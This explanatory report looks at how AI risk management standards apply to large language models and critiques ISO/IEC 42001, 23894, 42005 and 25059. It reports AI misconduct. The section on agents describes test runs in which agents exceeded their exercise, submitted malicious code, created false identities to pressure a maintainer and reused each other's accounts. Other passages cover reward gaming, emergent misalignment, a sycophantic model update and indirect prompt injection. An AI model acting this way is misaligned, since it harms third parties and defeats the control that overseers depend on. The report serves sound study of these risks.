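# Risk management standards for large language models: what they must add to existing AI standards

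## Standards, risk management and language models: the basic concepts

Risk management standards set out how an organisation should find the ways its products or activities can cause loss, judge how serious each one is and decide what to do about it. Engineers in fields like aviation and medical devices have used them for decades. Standards for artificial intelligence are newer, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most of them date from a time when an AI system did one narrow job, such as scoring loan applications. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, do many jobs, and standards bodies are now drafting documents to cover them. What those documents can require depends partly on much older rules about what a standard may contain, who has to agree to it and what the word "risk" covers.

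### What a standard is and who writes it

In their drafting rules, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document, established by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union uses a softer approach, in which a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and the EU has cited in its Official Journal.

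Many of the international AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1 is the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. SC 42 dates from 2017, according to ISO, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. National standards bodies hold the votes, while outside organisations such as Consumers International, the OECD and the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons have liaison status, which lets them comment and send experts.

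In Europe, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, writes the standards that the Commission has requested in support of the EU AI Act. It also adopts some of SC 42's work. In the United States, the best-known documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that people often mention alongside ISO standards. NIST consulted widely on it, but no committee of national bodies voted on the text, so it is not a standard in the ISO sense.

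### Requirements, guidance and types of document

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as an objectively verifiable criterion that a firm must meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, and a firm can ignore every recommendation in a document and still claim conformity.

ISO and IEC also restrict what a "shall" clause can require. Where possible, a requirement has to describe performance and leave the design open. In their example of a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement would state how stable and strong the table has to be under a given test. Drafters may include only requirements that somebody can verify, which excludes phrases like "sufficiently strong". They may not specify a product's reliability unless a known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. These rules seriously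 constrain standards for language models. A clause that a model "shall be adequately safe" would break them, and where no sound test of a property exists, drafters can at most recommend the property or require a step that an auditor can check, such as keeping a record of the tests the firm ran.

Publications also differ in how much agreement they require. An International Standard has passed at least one vote open to all the national bodies, under the procedure described below. A committee publishes a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when there is not enough support for a full standard. ISO describes it as a text for immediate use that also serves to gather feedback and may later become an International Standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, and two of them may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts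 with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report contains only information, with no requirements or recommendations.

A publication's type does not determine whether its contents are binding. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, is a full International Standard, but it consists of guidelines. The same is true of its AI companion, ISO/IEC 23894, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* describes as guidance for use with ISO 31000.

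The distinction between a management system standard and a product safety standard matters more for language models. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers how an organisation runs itself, including its policies, responsibilities, planning and reviews. In their procedural rules, ISO/IEC (2026) forbid such a standard to include product specifications, test methods or performance levels for what the organisation sells. A product safety standard contains these things for one product or a family of similar ones. A certificate against a management system standard can therefore be genuine and still carry no information about whether a particular model gives dangerous medical advice. Because the rules require this omission, redrafting a management system standard cannot fix it, although critics sometimes treat it as an oversight by the committee.

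### How a draft becomes a standard

An International Standard goes through the following stages. The periods are those in the current rules of ISO and IEC.

| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Committee members vote, normally for 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) must offer experts |
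| Preparation | Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, over several drafts if necessary |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | A six-week vote, with no further technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | The text appears within six weeks |

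Most of the argument over content should take place at the committee stage, which ends when the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. It does not require unanimity, and ISO/IEC add that even sustained opposition is not a veto. The enquiry vote is stricter, requiring two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes to publication without the approval vote. A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee obtains its single extension of up to a year.

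A Technical Specification goes through a much shorter process. After the working draft, it requires only one ballot, which lasts eight weeks. The committee stage is optional, and there is no enquiry stage. This makes it attractive for a subject that changes every few months, but the resulting document has weaker consensus behind it.

A committee draft is a proposal to the national bodies, and any sentence in it may be cut. The third edition of ISO 31000, ISO's *Risk management*, is at this stage, and comments on its committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

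### The risk management process, with a kettle

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, from a currency loss to a factory fire. Its process has the same core steps as most other risk management standards. The example of a firm about to sell an electric kettle, with invented numbers, can illustrate these steps.

The firm begins with the context and the criteria. The context includes who will use the kettle and for what. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is the manual for committees that write safety clauses into standards. It covers both intended use, which here is boiling water, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the supplier does not intend but which follows from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, people will heat soup in the kettle, and toddlers will pull the cord. The firm then sets a criterion, before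 it knows any results, of no more than one serious scald a year for every million kettles in use.

The next step is identification. The hazard is near-boiling water, the hazardous event is the kettle tipping over, and the harm is a scald. A careful firm also lists other hazards, such as electric shock, steam and a handle that works loose, because it won't analyse a hazard it hasn't listed.

In the analysis the firm estimates how severe the harm is and how probable. For severity it can borrow an existing scale. OPSS, the British product safety office, describes a European one with four categories, which runs from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. Under Guide 51 the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of the hazardous event, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose that one kettle in ten stands in a home with a toddler,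 that in such a home the chance of the child pulling down a hot kettle in a given year is one in a thousand, and that half of these falls end in a serious scald. Then

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 per kettle per year,

or 50 serious scalds a year among a million kettles.

Evaluation compares this result with the criterion. Fifty is far more than one, so the firm has to treat the risk. ISO/IEC put the remedies in a fixed order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. They explain that guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A shorter cord is a design change. If it cuts the yearly chance of a fall in a home with a toddler to one in 20,000, the total drops to 2.5 scalds. A locking lid, which holds back most of the water, might then reduce the share of falls that cause a serious scald from a half to a tenth. That would bring the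 total to 0.5, which is within the criterion. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The firm also has to check that the new lid does not send steam over the user's hand, since a measure against one risk can create another.

Once the kettle goes on sale, the firm monitors accident reports and returned kettles to check whether its estimates were right. Guide 51 states that few accidents do not necessarily imply a low risk, so a first year with few accidents proves little. If handles begin to come loose after eight months, the firm goes back to identification.

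With a product this familiar, a committee can do most of the risk assessment once for all manufacturers and write the results into a product safety standard as requirements, such as a maximum cord length and a tipping test. Guide 51 also allows a standard to supply the method and leave each manufacturer to identify and assess the hazards itself. ISO 14971, for medical devices, works this way. A committee can take the first approach only where it already knows the hazards, and with language models it knows some of them at best.

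### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad, so the definition covers an unexpected rise in sales as well as a lawsuit. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This includes harm to anyone's health or property, whether or not the organisation knows about it.

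Suppose the kettle firm sold a million of the original long-cord model before assessing the risk. Replacing them would cost £3 million. The firm's lawyers expect £1.5 million in claims over the life of the kettles, because many families will never sue, and an insurer offers to take on the claims for £1.8 million. If the firm's objective is profit, ISO 31000 gives it no reason to reject the insurance, which removes the uncertainty about that objective. Sharing a risk with another party is also a recognised form of risk treatment. Under Guide 51, however, the measure is children's injuries, and the insurance does not reduce the 50 scalds a year. The firm must still fix the kettle or stop selling it. Ziosi and colleagues avoid the term "risk treatment" because it includes options, such as transferring a risk, that do not reduce harm.

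The two definitions lead to the same decision if a firm counts its customers' safety among its objectives, but ISO 31000 leaves that choice to the firm. Whether the child's scald counts therefore depends on the objectives that management set at the start. Guide 51 also allows for cost. Its target is "tolerable risk", the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society, and cost effectiveness is one of the factors that help determine it. Cost can therefore affect how much harm is tolerable, but an injury to somebody else still counts as harm whatever the firm's objectives are.

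Ziosi and colleagues take the steps of the process from ISO 31000 and give priority to Guide 51 for the content. This division seems right for a technology that can hurt people who never chose to use it. But a chatbot that falsely names someone as a criminal, or a system that wrongly denies someone benefits, may damage neither health nor property, and on a strict reading of Guide 51 no harm has occurred. A standard for language models would therefore need a longer list of harms.

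### Model, system and agent

A large language model is a very large set of numbers that a program uses to predict the next piece of text. A developer adjusts these numbers by training on enormous amounts of text until the program predicts well. The program produces an answer by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training makes the answers more helpful. On its own, a model only turns one text into another. People use it through a system, which combines the model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a search engine or a company's files. One model can be part of a homework helper, a legal search tool and a program that drafts letters for a hospital. An agent is a system in which the model also chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might run code or send an email, check the result and choose the next step,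 with little or no human approval between steps.

The developer of a language model often sells a component and other firms decide what to build with it, whereas the kettle firm sold a finished product and could say what it was for. Some hazards, such as a tendency to invent facts, come with the model in every system. Others exist only in particular systems. For example, a model that can otherwise only write text could delete a customer's records if it were part of an agent with access to the database. A risk assessment of the model alone would miss that hazard, and an assessment of only the hospital's letter program would reveal little about the risks of the homework helper.

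## What large language models can and cannot do, and why it matters for risk

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the Chinese member of ISO, made the case for a separate document on generative AI in April 2024. Its proposal form, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists seven new features of the technology and nine risks. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images or code, but most of the entries concern language models. The form cites no evidence for any of them. The entries fall into five groups:

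| Subject | Features on the list | Risks on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended output | New content instead of classification; generation through ordinary conversation; convincing, human-like content | Unethical content; over-reliance and manipulation; leaks of sensitive information; copyright infringement |
| Variation | Greater randomness | None |
| False statements | None | Hallucination; faulty content that misleads downstream applications |
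| Knowledge and skill | Strong effect on how professions organise work | Help for malicious users who lack training |
| Adaptation and input | Cheap fine-tuning; long context and self-attention | Misleading a model that learns continuously from users; prompt-based attacks |

### Open-ended output, and how much of the list is new

Most of the difficulty for standards comes from the number of different outputs a language model can produce. A system that scores loan applications returns a number within a fixed range, so a tester can at least list every possible output. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text can produce 10^500 different answers of 100 pieces each. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for anyone to check.

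People need no training to operate large language models through ordinary conversation, and use has spread quickly. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites OECD figures that a third of individuals in member countries used generative AI in 2025. The share of firms using AI of any kind rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

A model can write convincingly and be wrong. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times in the training text, so a model learns them almost perfectly. A little-known person's date of birth follows no pattern, so a model can state it wrongly in flawless prose, and readers can't rely on clumsy writing to warn them of the error. The best-documented examples of such false statements come from lawyers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had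 found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the lawyers had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000. These filings show that trained professionals rely on output they have not verified, which is what SAC meant by over-reliance. The rise doesn't show that models invent more than they did, because it partly reflects wider use and probably closer checking.

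Much of the rest also applies to older AI. The outline attached to SAC's own proposal lists 21 risk sources across a system's life, from badly chosen objectives to careless disposal of data. It marks nine as the same in conventional AI, ten as the same but with a new form or a larger effect, and only two as new. The two new sources are generated content and reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards higher ratings. SAC worries that a model may learn to obtain the reward without doing what the raters wanted. Even this problem has a precedent in older AI. In 2016 OpenAI described a program for a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

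A risk that predates language models can still need new rules. Privacy is an example, since a language model can repeat personal details from its training text to anyone who asks the right question, while a loan-scoring system has no way to print them. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose systems amplify existing risks and add some of a different kind. But a committee that assumes everything about generative AI is new will duplicate much of the text in existing standards.

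### Where the randomness comes from

SAC correctly says that generated content is more random, since the same question can produce different answers, but it is wrong that this is "because generative AI is based on next token prediction". A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

At each step, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

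pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Other temperatures make the distribution sharper or flatter:

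| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The same text always gives the same logits and the same probabilities. Randomness enters only when the program draws a token according to those probabilities. The program could instead always take the most probable token, a setting usually called temperature zero, and the model would still be predicting the next token.

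The choice of temperature affects risk. If C is the first token of a dangerously wrong dose, a system at temperature 1 starts to write that dose in about nine answers out of a hundred. At 0.5 it does so in fewer than two, and at zero it never does. But if the wrong dose begins with A, a system at temperature zero starts to write it every time. A low temperature makes a system's answers more repeatable, which makes the system safer only if the answers it repeats are safe.

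In practice, answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of the additions inside a model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the logits can change which one the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. After they rewrote the model's arithmetic routines so that the server's load no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

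Many image generators refine random noise into a picture without predicting any next token, and their output varies too. So variation depends on the sampling and computation settings, which operators can control to some extent. A standard that treated randomness as a fixed property of the technology would have no basis for requesting these settings. Variation also affects how reliable a system is on simple work. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the best model scored 92.4% on a test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time.

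### Why models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. SAC attributes it to "strong generalization ability", meaning the ability to handle inputs unlike the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) instead attribute it to two causes, one in the first stage of training and the other in how developers score models afterwards.

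The first stage is pretraining, the initial training on text. To find out what errors it produces, they compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from error-free training text and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that, roughly,

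error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text at the threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, it must therefore write false ones at least 19% of the time, minus δ. The proof does not rely on next-token prediction, and it assumes perfectly accurate training data, which no developer has.

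A model can fail to tell true statements from false ones for several reasons. One is that arbitrary facts follow no pattern from which it could generalise. Kalai and colleagues show that when 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning draws on an estimator of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Einstein's birthday appears often enough for the model to learn it, but the model may get a birthday wrong if it appears only in a single obituary.

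Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered "1". Models also repeat mistakes from their training text and do poorly on questions very different from anything in it.

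Developers try to remove such errors in a second stage, post-training, but most benchmarks work against this by rewarding guesses. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. Subtracting nine points for a wrong answer would reverse the incentive, because guessing would then raise a model's average score only if it was more than 90% sure.

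SAC's explanation has some support. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. *Innovation* (2026) also ties hallucination to statements that go beyond the training corpus, but it counts as fact only what belongs to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The definition makes the link to generalisation almost automatic, and it is not the sense of "hallucination" that matters to a patient or a judge.

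The letter-counting case is evidence against SAC's claim, since the error disappeared when the model could apply a general method. Hallucination is also avoidable in a complete system. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that could never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would be safe but nearly useless, and the trade-off between safety and usefulness describes the problem better than strong generalisation does.

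Current measurements fit the account based on incentives. AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions, and its hallucination rate concerns the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of these on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a developer's blog post, listed these rates:

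| Model | Hallucination rate, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |

Generalisation does not easily explain such differences among strong models of the same period. GLM-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on a general index of ability, but its hallucination rate was a third as high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. Nine months after the paper, then, knowing the cause had not been enough to remove it.

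By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2% on an updated version of the benchmark, which Voss reported was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Because of the update, this figure can be compared only approximately with those from June. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. If a model answers 450 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 4.2% means it gives 23 wrong answers and declines 527 times, while a rate of 86% means it gives 473 wrong answers. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a lawyer or a nurse will get a false answer, because the benchmark's questions are much harder than most of theirs.

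SAC's related risk, that false content will mislead applications built on a model, therefore depends heavily on which model an application uses and whether the application can handle a refusal to answer. A legal search tool can pass "I don't know" on to the user, but a program that needs a value in every field of a form may produce an error when it receives the same reply.

### What current models can do

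The first risk on SAC's list is that easy access to knowledge will help malicious users who lack specialised training. Its examples are malware and chemical or biological weapons. In 2024 the risk was mostly that a chatbot could explain things, but models can now do much of the work.

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The month before, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote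 in 11 days under one researcher.

Long software tasks show a similar change. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to move Bun, a widely used developer tool of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another. His account is also evidence for the least technical of SAC's seven features, the effect on how professions organise work. SAC left this feature out of the attached outline, perhaps because it is a consequence of the technology and not a property of it.

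The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. Attackers and defenders need to be able to both find software flaws and exploit them. In a review that June, the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish how large the practical gain was in finding them.

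Evidence on weapons is weaker still, because nobody can run an experiment that would settle how much models help people make them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that models can give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report adds that it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles, such as obtaining ingredients and equipment, still hold people back. Régis and colleagues make the same point about cyber risk, where we can know that a model helps with certain tasks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become.

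SAC's first risk holds, and the phrase "access to knowledge" now understates it. How much harm results from what a model can do remains uncertain, and a risk estimate in the sense of Guide 51 must account for that harm.

### Fine-tuning, learning from users and hostile prompts

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a purpose by training it further on a small set of examples. According to SAC, it costs very little compared with the original training, and nobody needs permission to fine-tune an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, which the original model had not done. A firm that adapts a model for one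 task can therefore change its behaviour in others, and the developer's earlier safety tests no longer describe the model the firm is using.

Most chatbots do not learn continuously from user feedback, so SAC's warning that users can mislead a system that learns this way is overstated. Their parameters stay fixed while people use them, and if a chatbot seems to remember a user, the system has normally saved some text and inserted it into the next conversation. Much older systems, such as spam filters that adjust to every reported message, fit SAC's description better.

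The risk also arises more slowly when developers collect feedback and use it in later rounds of training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later named a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor. OpenAI had a chance to test that update before release, which a developer would not have if its system learned from every conversation.

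Prompt-based attacks differ from attacks on older systems because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that reads it may carry it out. This is known as indirect prompt injection. SAC lists long context and self-attention as a benefit to users, who get a better interactive experience. Self-attention, the mechanism by which a model gives different weight to different parts of its input, was already used in systems that only classified text. Long context matters more for risk, because it can let a model take in a company's whole archive, including anything an outsider has managed to place there.

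### Models that act

SAC's list of nine risks is weakest on agents. It mentions them once, as an example of the useful applications that generated content makes possible. The same entry warns that faulty content could lead downstream applications to take harmful actions, and the attached outline refers to uncontrollable model autonomy. But SAC mainly describes risks in which a model produces content and a person or program then misuses or misreads it.

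The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a July 2026 test of seven models in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

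Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was pursuing its assigned task and kept looking for a way to complete it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. This probably encouraged the conduct, although some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. The instructions also didn't forbid the conduct, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

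Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. It would be a mistake to read this as a 21% chance of misconduct. All the runs came from a single evaluation, under conditions in which the public cannot use the model. They were not independent either: one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and used the accounts it had left behind. (This is also a case of one agent influencing the next without any learning, in the sense of training, taking place.)

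Anthropic has described four other incidents of this kind, all in cybersecurity tests by one evaluation partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A search of Anthropic's records found no further cases as serious. Régis and colleagues mention recent incidents with agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. These cases come from testing, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity in ordinary use. But firms now give agents long unsupervised tasks, so AISI (2026) considers the episode relevant beyond evaluations.

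In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to test whether the model had mistaken the whole internet for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A safety assessment based on a model's answers to questions would have missed this behaviour, as would a list of risks that treats text as a model's only output.

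## What existing AI standards require and where they stop

By June 2026 SC 42 had not published a standard on the risks of language models, so firms that use these models have to work with documents about AI in general. Suppose a broadband company buys access to a model and builds it into a customer service assistant that uses the company's help pages to answer questions about bills, faults and refunds. The assistant holds 10,000 conversations a week. Before the launch, the managers need to know what rate of wrong answers is acceptable, which test would reveal the true rate, and who has to test again when the supplier replaces the model with a newer one.

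### ISO/IEC 42001: managing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the European edition, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them, so it covers the broadband company as well as the model's developer. It is the only document in this section that firms commonly get certified against.

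The company must write an AI policy and set criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses the assistant's risks and plans how to treat them, and designated managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. The company must also assess how the assistant could affect individuals and society, audit its own system, and have top management review the results. Nearly every step produces a record that an auditor can read.

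Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific measures such as keeping event logs. A firm need not adopt them all. It compares its own measures with the list and records, in a statement of applicability, which controls it uses and why it left out the rest. Several bear directly on the assistant:

| Subject of the control | What the company writes down | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Its tests and the criteria for using them | Which tests, how many questions and what score is good enough |
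| Operation and monitoring | How it will monitor, repair and update the assistant | How often to check the answers |
| Event logs | When the assistant records its activity | How much of each conversation to keep |
| Suppliers and responsibilities | Which tasks belong to the company and which to the supplier | Who tests again after an update |

Suppose the company accepts a wrong answer in 2% of conversations, or 200 a week, and tests the assistant on 500 questions from old call records. A competitor could accept 5%, test 40 questions, and hold the same certificate. An auditor might object that 40 questions are too few, because 42001 requires risk assessments to give consistent and valid results, but would have no minimum number to cite. The guidance that accompanies the controls mentions that an evaluation plan can cover acceptable error rates, but the firm chooses the rate.

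42001 requires the company to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but it does not settle whether a new version of a supplied model is a significant change. If the supplier switches versions without an announcement, the company may not know that it has something to assess. A careful company would require notice of updates in its contract, but a company could also write down a division of responsibilities that never mentions them.

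The ISO and IEC rules for management system standards would not allow a revision of 42001 to supply the missing test or rate, but the revision could define the event that triggers a new assessment, since that is a matter of process.

A firm must also determine its role under 42001, for example as a provider, producer or customer of AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models blur these roles. If the broadband company fine-tunes the model on its own call records, it remains the supplier's customer but has also produced a model the supplier never tested.

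ISO published 42001 in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, though the committee had begun work on it well before then. The text has not changed since. The European standard and the edition that the Dutch standards body NEN (2026) issued in March 2026 are both identical to the original. Adoption in Europe does not by itself make 42001 a harmonised standard. In June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects showed no revision under way. It included a published standard for the bodies that certify firms, ISO/IEC 42006, and an early project to write guidance on implementing 42001.

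### Guidance on risk, impact and quality

ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to apply each step of the ISO 31000 risk management process to AI. The process usually produces a risk register, which lists risks with their causes, consequences and controls. The broadband company's register might include the risk that the assistant invents a refund rule. To identify such risks, the company can use market data, incident reports about similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. An annex to the standard lists sources of risk, including complex environments, hardware problems, lack of transparency and immature technology. The company should also consider how its controls might fail. If it uses a filter to catch invented refund rules, the register should include the chance that the filter misses one.

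23894 is guidance, so nobody can certify a firm against it. The company can still use it to carry out the risk assessment that 42001 requires and show the register to its auditor. The likelihood of an invented refund rule is hard to estimate, and 23894 contains no test for measuring it. The standard lists objectives such as fairness, privacy and robustness, but it does not list the truth of generated text as a separate objective.

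ISO lists no revision of 23894 either. The standard may need one for an unrelated reason: it follows the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 clause by clause, and a third edition of ISO 31000 is now in draft.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. The company would describe the assistant, its intended uses and its foreseeable misuse, then list the people it affects, the benefits and harms to each group, and the measures the company has taken. The list of people may be the most useful part. Most customers who get a wrong answer about their router lose half an hour, but a customer whose medical alarm runs over the same connection could lose the ability to call for help. A good impact assessment should reveal this difference, which a test that counts every wrong answer equally would hide. The company might then decide that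 a person must handle every question about alarms.

But 42005 has no rule for deciding whether the remaining harm is acceptable, and firms can't be certified against it because it is only guidance. ISO lists no revision of it. Ziosi and colleagues find that other impact assessment tools are similarly loose and don't specify whether a firm should assess well-being, fairness, privacy, safety or something else.

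ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of properties for specifying and evaluating a system. It adds properties that matter for AI to an older software quality model. These include robustness, transparency and intervenability, which is an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs. The standard also states that machine learning systems do not give correct results in all circumstances.

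The company can use these headings to write its requirements. Under correctness it might write that 98% of answers must agree with the help pages, and under intervenability that a staff member can take over any conversation within a minute. 25059 provides the headings but no pass mark, so the company chooses the numbers itself. A laboratory could then check the assistant against them.

This is the only one of the four documents that SC 42 is rewriting. According to ISO, voting on the draft second edition had closed by June 2026. The committee has also begun to replace the companion guide on quality evaluation. The new guide's working title adds the word "measurement", so it may contain more help with tests, but the project was still at the preparatory stage.

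### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, "map" covers a system's context and possible impacts, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers decisions about how to respond to risks. The framework divides these functions into 72 more detailed outcomes that describe a well-run organisation, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

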